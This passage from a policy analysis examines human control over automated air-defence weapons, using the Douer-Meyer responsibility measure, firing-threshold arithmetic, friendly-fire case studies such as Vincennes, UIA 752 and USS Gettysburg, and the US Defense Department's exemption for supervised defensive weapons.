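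He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. Bode and Watts reach a similar view from four case studies of air defence failures, and write that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

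Hawley bases his argument on experience rather than experiments. But a senior warrant officer who helped investigate the 2003 losses told him that in his 1992 warning he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

### Measuring what the operator adds

An operator can be present, awake and free to object, and still make almost no difference to what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a way of putting a number on this. Their measure is

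responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is what the person does, and Y is what the machine recommends. H(X), the entropy of the person's actions, measures how hard they are to predict. H(X|Y) measures how hard they are to predict once the machine's recommendation is known. The result is 0 per cent if the person always follows the machine and 100 per cent if the person's choices have no connection with its recommendations.

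Suppose a machine classifies half the objects it detects as threats and half as harmless. An operator who agrees with 90 per cent of the classifications of each kind scores 47 per cent, while one who agrees with 99 per cent scores only 8 per cent.

In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and had to judge from its length whether it was intact or defective. Defective items were mostly longer, but the two groups overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Each student made 100 decisions with an accurate machine (right 87 per cent of the time) and 100 with a poorer one (69 per cent). Only the second 50 decisions in each set counted as the test. Douer and Meyer compared the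 students' responsibility with what it would have been if they had combined the rectangle's length and the machine's classification perfectly.

| Student's own ability | Machine | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poorer | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Poorer | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The better the machine is, the less often a person should overrule it, so he has less to contribute. When the machine is much more accurate than he is, most of his disagreements with it are his own mistakes. Students with low ability should therefore nearly always have followed the accurate machine, but they overruled it far too often. Together, they and the machine distinguished the items less well than the machine would have alone.

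A second experiment, with 30 new students who all had the hard task, repeated this result: predicted responsibility was again 12 per cent, and measured responsibility was 43. Douer and Meyer then gave the same students an equally sensitive machine set to raise alarms much more readily. It showed red 80 per cent of the time, and only about half of those alarms were correct. Predicted responsibility rose to 73 per cent and measured responsibility to 85. In last-ditch defence, designers have good reason to make a weapon react readily, because a missed missile can do so much damage. A human judge has more useful work to do with such a weapon, but very little time to do it when the missile is fast.

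The students trusted a good machine too little, which seems to contradict Hawley's account of Patriot crews trusting theirs too much. The difference may arise because the students looked at each rectangle themselves and learned after every decision whether they had been right. A Patriot crew sees the target only through the system and rarely finds out that a label was wrong. So too much trust is probably not inevitable, and feedback should help correct it.

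Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which fits the laboratory result. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks. Working together reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it when the AI was not.

A high score on this measure doesn't show that the operator is doing any good, because an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100 per cent. An operator can also be useful and score low. Suppose the machine flags half of all tracks, and the operator agrees with everything except one flagged track in 1,000, which he correctly recognises as an airliner. His score is about 0.6 per cent, yet he has saved everyone on board. Douer and Meyer say that the measure gives an average contribution and cannot be used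 to judge a single past event. They also did not test decisions under time pressure. Their students had 30 seconds for each rectangle and no lives were at stake, so the percentages don't transfer to a gun crew.

Douer and Meyer's warning about weapons is still reasonable. They borrow the example of an operator in a closed room who presses a button to fire whenever a light comes on. He approves every shot but knows nothing that the machine doesn't. An operator who can see only the weapon's own display is in nearly the same position. A separate source of information, such as a camera, a flight plan or a radio, would help him most.

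### What the directive requires of the controls

The Department of Defense directive requires the interface to have understandable controls, feedback on status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and each requirement addresses a kind of failure that has occurred.

In 2003, the Patriot display could have made the controls understandable with a plain warning that bringing a launcher to "ready" would fire it at the current track. The warning would have taken almost no effort to add and might have saved the F/A-18's pilot.

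Operators need to see the status of the incoming information as well as the weapon's. On the night of Gettysburg's mistake, the data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours, and the IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks. Investigators found that misplaced trust in both systems contributed to the shots. A display that marked each affected track "IFF unreliable" would have given the crew a reason to doubt the track's identification, which a status light elsewhere in the room might not have done.

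Clear procedures for switching a function off are less helpful if the operator can only switch off everything. Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley calls mostly all-or-none, may force a crew worried about one track to choose between risking a friendly jet and leaving their own battery undefended. A veto on a single track is much easier to use because the weapon continues to engage the others.

The directive also says that a weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request more operator input. This rule is valuable because it doesn't rely on a person to notice the problem, but it works only if the system detects that it has gone outside those limits. The computer that labelled the Tornado a missile detected no problem because the track fitted its criteria.

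The interface requirements don't specify how many seconds an operator must have to interrupt or how often a crew must stop a wrong shot. A well-labelled button that nobody can reach in time could therefore satisfy their wording.

### Whether the proposed remedies work

**Alerts for uncertain tracks** could make the raid of 40 drones manageable if they flag few enough tracks. One operator has time for 14 checks, so he could check six flagged tracks but not 20. The alerts may also miss friendly drones. If two of the 40 are friendly and the alerts flag 90% of friendly drones, the weapon will still attack 0.2 friendly drones on average, even with a perfect operator. People also learn to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, so a high-confidence misidentification may get even less attention than it would without alerts.

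One improvement would be to require the operator's permission before the weapon fires at flagged tracks, while still letting it fire at the rest unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator ran out of time, the weapon would then not fire at the doubtful drones. However, a real attacker with an unusual radar signature might get through.

**Drills with planted errors** let operators practice handling errors they would otherwise almost never see. If a real error occurs once in 150 watches, planting one every tenth watch would provide 15 practice cases in the same period. Cowen and Williams recommend regular simulation of critical events for this reason, but report no trial of it. The Army added situations like those of 2003 to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's labels. Hawley found that the old mistakes still happened in operational tests, especially when events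 departed from the script. Drills therefore need errors the crew has not rehearsed. They also need a clear boundary between exercises and real operations, or a crew may dismiss a real missile as another planted track.

Hawley wants broader changes in training and crew roles. He says trainees should work through hard cases until they learn from experience when to trust the system. The Army should judge them on how well they control engagements, since its own inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". He also wants the Army to keep operators in the job long enough to become good at it, which its normal system of postings prevents. He suggests air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as models, where people stay wary of small errors even when things are going well. He admits that this is hard to copy, and that the extreme situations in which skill matters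 most are difficult to simulate.

Training cannot make up for a bad display, as Cowen and Williams also stress. Hawley recommends letting experienced operators try prototypes while engineers can still change the design. In the usual American process, most of the serious evaluation comes near the end, when little time or money is left for redesign.

**Fewer weapons or tracks per operator** is the simplest remedy to calculate. Three people sharing the 40 drones would have 11 seconds for each, just enough for the ten-second check, if they could divide the sky without overlap. A second person watching the same tracks could also catch mistakes, if that person had independent information and was willing to contradict a senior officer. The Navy found too little forceful backup on Gettysburg, even though the control room was full of people. The cruiser had spent nearly 60 per cent of its time at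 sea away from the carrier it was protecting, and an officer in the group complained that the group's joint training had been too short to learn from.

An armed force could test each of these remedies by adding a friendly track to an exercise without warning the crew and recording whether they stop the shot in time. To be 95 per cent confident that crews succeed at least nine times in ten, it would need 29 successes in a row (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05), from different crews and preferably near the end of a long, dull watch.

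## Doubtful targets under time pressure

A target is doubtful when the evidence about it fits both a threat and something else. A fast object flying straight at a warship could be an anti-ship missile or a jet returning to a carrier a few miles away. To tell which it is, the crew need a measurement that would differ between the two. Measuring speed and course more precisely doesn't help if a missile and a jet would both produce the same values.

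Probability theory makes this exact. If a threat and a harmless object are equally likely, the odds of a threat are 1, and new evidence changes the odds like this:

new odds of a threat = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it is a threat ÷ chance of the evidence if it is harmless)

When the fraction is close to 1, even alarming evidence barely changes the probability of a threat. Suppose a crew think an approaching aircraft is equally likely to be an attacker or an airliner that has just taken off, and then see that it is climbing. If 1 in 20 attackers would be climbing at that moment, and practically every such airliner would be, the fraction is 0.05 and the probability of a threat falls to about 5 per cent. If somebody misreads the height and reports a descent, which half of attackers but only 1 in 50 such airliners would show, the fraction is 25 and the probability rises to 96 per cent.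 These figures are invented, but a mistake of this kind contributed to the shooting down of an airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people.

A crew can fire at something harmless or hold fire at a real threat. USS Stark's crew made the second error in 1987. If the evidence stays the same, a crew that guards harder against one error will make the other more often, and only better evidence reduces both.

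### A threshold for firing

The earlier formula for the cost of holding fire becomes simpler if the interceptor always works. With C1 as the cost of wrongly firing and C2 as the cost of wrongly holding fire, firing is the cheaper choice once p, the probability of a threat, is high enough:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Taking the 37 sailors who died on USS Stark as C2 gives these thresholds:

| If the target is harmless, it is | C1 | C2 | Fire when p exceeds |
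|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner with 290 people aboard | 290 | 37 | 0.89 |
| An airliner with 176 people aboard | 176 | 37 | 0.83 |
| A fighter with two aircrew | 2 | 37 | 0.05 |
| A drone with nobody aboard | 0 | 37 | 0 |

A crew who are 60 per cent sure that a target is hostile should hold fire if the only other possibility is an airliner, but should fire if the only other possibility is a friendly fighter. In practice they may not know which of the two it would be. If a harmless target is equally likely to be the large airliner or the fighter, C1 averages 146 and the threshold for firing is 0.80.

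The sum counts only deaths, and it treats all deaths alike. The law does not simply trade civilians against soldiers, so a commander cannot make an attack on an airliner lawful by showing that more sailors than passengers were at risk. The formula also leaves out how a mistaken shot may affect relations between two countries. Nor does it show how to estimate p, so a frightened crew can use the correct threshold and still misjudge the probability.

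Its most serious gap for a crew under pressure is that it offers only two choices, when often the crew could also check first. Suppose a track has a 30 per cent chance of being a missile that would kill 37 people, and is otherwise a friendly fighter with a crew of two. An interceptor fired at once would stop a missile nine times in ten. If the crew first made a 20-second check that established what the track was, the interceptor would stop a missile only eight times in ten.

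- Firing at once costs 0.3 × 0.1 × 37 + 0.7 × 2, or 2.5 lives on average.
- Checking first costs 0.3 × 0.2 × 37, or 2.2 lives.

Checking is slightly better than firing at once, although the target meets the 0.05 threshold for firing. If the delay reduced the interceptor's chance of success to six in ten, checking would lead to 4.4 expected deaths, and firing at once would be the better choice.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

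On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing everyone aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation and could compare the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. The times below are in UTC, to approximately the nearest minute.

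| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away | The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats |
| 06:48 | A civil transponder code | An operator looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it |
| 06:49 | A steady climb along a civil airway | The ship began radio warnings |
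| 06:50 | The civil code only | An operator reported a military code, and others began to call the track an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | A continuing climb | Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:53 | A continuing climb | Crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up; Rogers still waited |
| 06:54 | About 12,000 feet and 380 knots, still climbing, 10 miles away | Rogers turned the firing key, and the ship launched two missiles |

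The missiles hit about 20 seconds later. Aegis had measured the airliner's height correctly throughout. The large screens in the control room showed each track's position and course but not its height. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, a sailor had to read numbers off a small display and compare them in his head. Meanwhile, the ship was turning so hard at high speed that loose objects fell about the room.

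The military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield, because the operator seems to have left his IFF equipment pointed there after the airliner had flown on. The flight was also 27 minutes late, and the Gulf's several time zones made the timetable harder to use.

Fogarty's team found no equipment fault that explained the reports of a descent. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway pointed to a possible technical cause. When several ships shared their tracks, the network had given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for a distant aircraft. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read the other aircraft's altitude. The two explanations could both be true, since a crew expecting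 an attack had little reason to question an altitude reading that seemed to confirm it.

The crew learned less from the unanswered radio warnings than they thought. Vincennes sent seven warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive and three on the civil emergency frequency. The airline pilots were busy talking to air traffic controllers, and they might not have realized that a warning to an unidentified "Iranian fighter" or to an aircraft at a given ground speed was meant for them. An airliner was therefore about as likely as an attacker to leave the warnings unanswered.

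Some people at the scene doubted the label. An officer on Vincennes said that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the nearby frigate Sides, Commander David Carlson judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was not sending out the radar signals a fighter would use in an attack. He did not press this view with Vincennes's crew before the launch.

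Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and accepted that he had acted prudently given what his crew told him. Rogers let the aircraft come ten miles past the limit he had announced, which gave it an extra minute and a half. During that time he heard false reports that it was descending, which made him more certain that it was a threat.

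### Ukraine International 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation, but kept its airspace open to airliners. A Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran at 06:12 local time with 176 people aboard. An air defence operator shot it down less than three minutes later. This chronology comes from the 2021 final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, which relied on information from the Iranian armed forces.

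1. **Before the flight.** The crew of a mobile short-range missile unit moved it a short distance and failed to realign it properly. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees.
2. **Just before 06:14.** The operator detected the airliner. Because of the alignment error, an aircraft climbing away from the airport to the south-east of the unit seemed to be coming at Tehran from the south-west.
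3. **About 20 seconds later.** He announced the target over the communications network, but the message did not reach the coordination centre.
4. **About 20 seconds after that.** He had heard nothing, took the aircraft for a threat and fired. The rules required him to have permission.
5. **Within the next half-minute or so.** The first missile exploded close to the aircraft. The operator still had a target on his radar and fired a second.
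6. **06:18.** The aircraft hit the ground.

A person again decided to fire. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said a few days later that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had only ten seconds to decide. According to the Board's chronology, the operator had about 45 seconds between detection and launch. That was still very little time, and he could not reach his superiors.

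The alignment error explains less of the mistake than it seems to, because turning every bearing by the same angle changes where an aircraft appears in the sky but not its height, speed or distance. The airliner's last transponder signals put it about 2,400 metres above sea level, flying at roughly 140 metres a second and climbing. A cruise missile near its target normally flies low and does not climb steadily. If the unit's radar measured height properly, its readings gave the operator a reason to doubt that the target was a missile, but the published account doesn't record whether he looked at them.

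In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned to destroy the airliner. It blamed both the operator and reckless decisions by senior Iranian officials, and said that Iran had not fully explained how the operator misidentified the target. If Iran had closed its airspace to civilian flights for a few hours, he would not have had to distinguish airliners from threats.

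### USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18s

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two jets from Harry S. Truman, the carrier it was protecting. The captain decided to fire. The US Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out, so the outline below combines press accounts of it with a reading by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*.

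| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 18:15 | Gettysburg loses the data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft |
| 20:03 | The carrier's jets have attacked Houthi targets in Yemen and start back |
| Just after 21:00 | The data link returns; two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
| By 21:51 | The strike aircraft have landed, but tankers and patrolling jets are still in the air |
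| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | It fires its first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires a second, at the other jet |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain orders no halt |

The crew had good reason to expect missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who said the carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. But in Shukla's chronology, the cruiser fired at the jets more than two hours after the last interceptions. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation, describes some confusion on the cruiser about whether the attack was over.

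According to Shukla, the ship's log showed that its encrypted IFF had failed an average of eleven times a day during the week before, and had failed and been reset five times in the last five hours. The watch did not report those five failures to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF. Because the equipment was failing about once an hour, a missing reply was even weaker evidence than usual that an aircraft was hostile, but the watch that had just taken over did not know that.

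The three-hour outage had ended well before the shots, but the data link had also dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours, as TWZ reports in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A friendly jet normally reports its position over this link, but that function was not working properly on Gettysburg. The second system that could have identified the jets as friendly was therefore also faulty.

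While the new watch was settling in, the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage so the ship's helicopter could land. The carrier's radar aircraft also had a radar fault at about this time, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). TWZ adds that full coverage returned only shortly before the engagements. The jets may therefore have seemed to appear suddenly, as a low missile does when it crosses the horizon, though this explanation is not in the published findings.

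Some of the crew thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and this belief probably did more harm than any other single fault. In the formula for odds, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so someone who rules out the harmless explanation at the start will keep seeing a threat whatever the evidence shows. The mistake began before take-off, because Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes and its crew had only a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the patrolling jets. The group had also cut a joint exercise from ten days to two because it lacked a refuelling ship.

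The first jet was in fact flying at about 2,000 feet and 300 knots (154 metres a second), roughly half the speed reported for Houthi cruise missiles. It had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, and its crew had switched off their electronic warfare equipment to land. They saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected.

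The other jet was five nautical miles behind, at about 5,000 feet. Its crew saw the first explosion and called mayday, but Gettysburg had fired a second missile within a minute. The pilot accelerated and manoeuvred, and the missile passed close behind the jet. The airmen say its motor burned out and it exploded in the water. The Washington Times wrote that it "deactivated", which might suggest that someone on the cruiser aborted it, but nothing published shows that an order from the ship saved the crew.

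Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire. It is unclear from the public accounts whether somebody recognised the jet, the captain had begun to have doubts, or the crew ran out of time.

The carrier's group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior countermands him. This gave the staff on the carrier a veto over the cruiser crew's decisions, much like an operator's veto over an automatic weapon. It failed as an operator's veto can, because the battle watch captain did not use it in time. Investigators also thought that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The shots were only about 40 seconds apart, so that criticism is severe unless he knew of the first launch at once. TWZ reports that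 people called for a ceasefire at some point and that others ignored or did not hear them.

One operator on the cruiser may have known what the first jet was. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial article, argues that he might have averted the disaster by telling the captain aloud. It also claims that another track-sharing system would have removed any chance of the mistake if it had been working. That claim is too strong, because TWZ reports that the ship repeatedly failed to match IFF replies with that system's tracks.

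### The frigate Hessen and the F-15s over Kuwait

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. Neither reached it because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. The German defence ministry later said that the crew had first asked allied forces about the drone and that nobody had recognised it as theirs.

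The crew misidentified the drone, but their decision is easier to defend than the others. An MQ-9 carries nobody, so a mistaken shot would have meant lost money and some embarrassment, while a real attack drone could have killed sailors. The crew had also checked before firing, but the check failed because the drone belonged to a separate American operation, and whoever answered their question evidently did not know about it.

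Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation, but did not say who or what had fired. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites press reports, not officially confirmed, that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. If the reports are right, a pilot chose each target and no supervised defensive weapon was involved.

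New Lines Magazine asked whether all three jets had failed to answer by IFF or the fault lay in the shooter's interrogation. Arithmetic favours a fault on the shooter's side. If each jet's equipment had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail together once in 125,000 times. A fault or omission by the shooter, or a code that was wrong for the whole formation, would explain all three losses.

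### Whether people need more time and authority

In the three main cases, people had between 45 seconds and seven minutes to decide, and in each case there was information somewhere that could have shown the aircraft was not a threat.

| Aircraft | From detection to launch | Fact that pointed away from an attack | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | About 7 minutes | It was climbing and sending a civil code | In the ship's own computer |
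| Ukraine International 752 | About 45 seconds | It was a scheduled departure, and climbing | With air traffic control, and probably on the unit's radar |
| First F/A-18 | One to two minutes | It had checked in to land | With controllers on the carrier |

The Iranian operator had too little time. With another minute, he might have reached the coordination centre, or the aircraft might have climbed too high to be mistaken for a cruise missile. The Patriot losses of 2003 support the same point, since a battery that had more time to examine a false missile track held its fire.

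The other two cases support it much less. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators concluded that people across the carrier's group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Rogers had several minutes. Extra time helps a crew that uses it to get information from outside its own chain of reports, but crew members who keep repeating the same label to each other may only grow more certain of it.

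More authority would not obviously have helped either. On the night of the Gettysburg shots, the battle watch captain and the admiral could both have ordered a halt. Carlson needed no special authority to say over the radio that he thought the aircraft was harmless. The Iranian operator fired without authority. A physical lock that only headquarters could release would have stopped him, but it would also have left his unit defenceless against a real missile whenever communications failed.

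The crew lacked a quick way to contradict people and the habit of doing so, which the Navy calls forceful backup. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, mentions only training, backup and cohesion, not the faulty equipment, which makes the accident sound more purely human than it was. Sailors need information to contradict their captain, and the systems that should have provided it on that ship kept breaking down.

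Training crews to hesitate can also be dangerous. Shukla writes that the group sharply reduced its flying after the accident and tightened its air defence procedures. He regards that loss of confidence as an opening for an enemy. If a crew's new caution delays its response to a sea-skimming missile detected at 25 km by 20 seconds, it may lose the ship.

### Whether a bounded machine would have erred less

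Suppose that Aegis or the Iranian unit had been in an automatic mode with narrow limits, and that nobody could fire in any other way. The invented Aegis rule given earlier would engage only tracks below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, among other conditions. Here is how the four aircraft that people fired at compare with it:

| Aircraft | Height | Speed | Would the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
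| Iran Air 655 | About 3,700 m | About 195 m/s | No |
| Ukraine International 752 | About 2,400 m above sea level | About 140 m/s | No |
| First F/A-18 | About 610 m | About 154 m/s | No |
| Second F/A-18 | About 1,500 m | Not published | No |

All four were flying far too high to meet the rule, and the three with a published speed were also too slow, so the rule would have spared them even without a working IFF. People nearby shouting about an attack also don't affect how a computer classifies a target. These points strongly support automatic engagement where sea-skimming missiles are the only threat.

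However, Rogers feared a fighter, and a rule that ignores everything above 50 metres would leave a ship open to aircraft and to missiles that dive from a height. Suppose the Navy had widened the rule to engage any aircraft that came from Iran, kept closing to 20 nautical miles and gave no friendly military reply. The airliner met those conditions by about 06:53, so the machine would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did. An exemption for civil transponder codes would have saved the passengers, but an attacker can also send a civil code, and the US Navy in the Gulf had to allow for that.

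Faults in the equipment that supplies a machine's data can also cause it to make mistakes. The widened rule depends on IFF, which had been failing for weeks on Gettysburg. A naval officer told reporters that the underlying problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet, according to TWZ, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar faults in its own account. Such a mistake was still possible 36 years after Vincennes, even though Gettysburg had far more advanced sensors and networking, as TWZ noted in *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

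The comparison is also unfair to people because these cases were selected for human error. Choosing the Patriot losses instead, in which software labelled friendly jets as missiles, would make the machine look worse. A fair test would compare human and machine error rates over the same traffic, but nobody has published those figures. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg shots. That count of real threats doesn't include the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

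In these cases, a narrow rule would have been better used to block a person's shot. Before a launch, the computer could compare the label people have given a track with what the sensors measure, and hold the missile if the two conflict. On Vincennes, it would have shown "climbing, civil code" beside the supposed attacking fighter, and on Gettysburg, "154 m/s at 610 metres" beside the supposed sea-skimming missile. The captain could override the block, but only after reading the reason for it.

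If overriding the check took three seconds, a missile flying at 306 metres a second would come about 900 metres closer. That matters little at long range, and the check could switch itself off close to the ship, where the delay would matter more. A crew as sure of the threat as the one on Vincennes might still have overridden the check. Blocking mistaken shots could not have helped USS Stark, whose crew did not fire on a real threat.

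## Which uses count as defence

Shooting at sea-skimming missiles and shooting at approaching aircraft both count as "defence", though automatic fire is far safer against missiles. Whether a use counts as defence matters because US policy exempts supervised defensive weapons from a review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

### Why defence gets special treatment

Four features of a gun like Phalanx make automatic fire easier to accept:

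- **The threat is already on its way.** Somebody has launched the missile or shell, so the defender isn't deciding whether to start a fight. A shell in flight also has no innocent explanation, whereas an approaching aircraft may have several.
- **The target usually has nobody aboard.** Destroying it by mistake wastes ammunition, and the only people at risk are those under the debris or in the line of fire.
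- **The weapon guards a known place.** Its crew can learn the local traffic, agree safe corridors and block the sectors where friends are.
- **Its range is short.** A gun that reaches 2 km covers about 12.6 square kilometres of ground. A missile battery that reaches 100 km covers about 31,400, which is 2,500 times as much, and it will have far more harmless aircraft within reach.

Lack of time explains why a defender wants automatic fire, but it does not make automatic fire safe.

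| Weapon and intended target | Already launched | Nobody aboard | Known place | Short range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base gun against rockets and shells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's close-in gun against missiles | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the ship moves | Yes |
| Vehicle protection against anti-tank rounds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patriot or Aegis against ballistic missiles | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
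| Patriot or Aegis against aircraft | Often unclear | No | Mostly | No |
| Base gun or laser against drones | Often unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interceptor drone against drones | Often unclear | Yes | Not if it roams | No |

Only the base gun firing at rockets and shells has all four features. Some of the other uses partly compensate for the features they lack. A tank drives through places its crew have never seen, but its protection system has such a short reach that it mainly endangers people standing nearby. A drone near a base may belong to a hobbyist, but shooting it down by mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. Patriot and Aegis, when fired at aircraft, have little to compensate for the features they lack.

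The table describes intended targets, and a mistaken target can be quite different, like the crewed Tornado that Patriot labelled as a missile.

An attack reported from Ukraine has none of these features. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected the specific target, apparently the propane tanks. The drone was far from its operators, in a place full of people, and no incoming threat required a fast response.

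### The exemption of 2012 and its replacement

Under the US directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt under a provision that the Department of Defense wrote in 2012 and rewrote in 2023.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any, except that the weapon may not select humans | "Materiel targets" |
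| Purpose | "Local defense" against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same for crewed sites and platforms, but absent from the clause on uncrewed vehicles |
| Sites | Static defence of "manned installations" | Installations with personnel, even if the weapon is somewhere else on the network |
| Ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard | Defence from on board | Defence from on board, through a network, or both |
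| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt when "operationally deployed" |

A networked gun placed 5 km in front of a base, on the side the drones come from, can engage a drone flying at 50 metres a second 100 seconds sooner than a gun inside the fence. A networked ship can also protect another that has run out of missiles. But these weapons depend on the network. If a track arrives three seconds late, a jet flying at 250 metres a second is 750 metres from its reported position, unless the software corrects for the delay. The link can also fail completely, as it did on USS Gettysburg.

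The clause on uncrewed vehicles is the larger change. Its wording is "for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels", and it doesn't require the defence to be local or the attack to be urgent. The directive's glossary doesn't define "defending". A weapon that shoots down a missile aimed at a drone clearly qualifies. A weapon that destroys a radar that might later guide such a missile arguably qualifies too, since a radar is materiel and destroying it protects the drone. The drafters may not have meant to include this use, but the clause doesn't rule it out.

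### What the exemption removes

An exempt weapon does not need the two senior approvals, each of which must come from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its developers still have to design it to allow appropriate human judgment, test it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and train its operators. Lawyers still have to review it. The Department of Defense also wants acquisition officials to record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, and it forbids commanders to use the weapon outside the exempt purposes without senior approval.

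So most of what the senior officials would check is already somebody's duty. Skipping their review mainly removes a second look by people who don't run the programme. One of their checks also has no direct counterpart in the general duties. Before development, they must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", such as a passing airliner. The legal review and the testing partly cover these risks, but less explicitly.

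The exemption also applies to later changes. If engineers replaced a gun's fixed rule with a trained classifier, the new version would need more testing but no senior review, as long as its intended use stayed within the exemption. A substantial change to the algorithms can trigger a new review, however, for a weapon that originally needed senior approval. This difference is hard to justify, because a trained classifier can make a gun's mistakes harder to predict even though its purpose is the same.

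In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 text omits that exclusion, but it requires legal reviews in a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't apply to.

It is hard to tell how much protection the senior review adds. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had needed the review, or any that did had received a waiver, so by then weapons without an exemption had not gone through it either.

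The ordinary duties are therefore the main safeguard, and there is some evidence that Pentagon teams don't always follow related guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office responsible for teaching those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The principles come from a memo and are weaker than the directive's requirements. Ten projects are also a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But an armed force would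 rely on monitoring after deployment to find out that a counter-drone gun had begun to mistake birds for drones.

### Five hard cases

An armed drone might escort an unarmed surveillance drone over enemy territory and shoot at whatever attacks it. The 2012 text did not exempt this use, because neither drone has anyone aboard to protect. The 2023 text exempts it if an operator supervises the armed drone and it fires at materiel.

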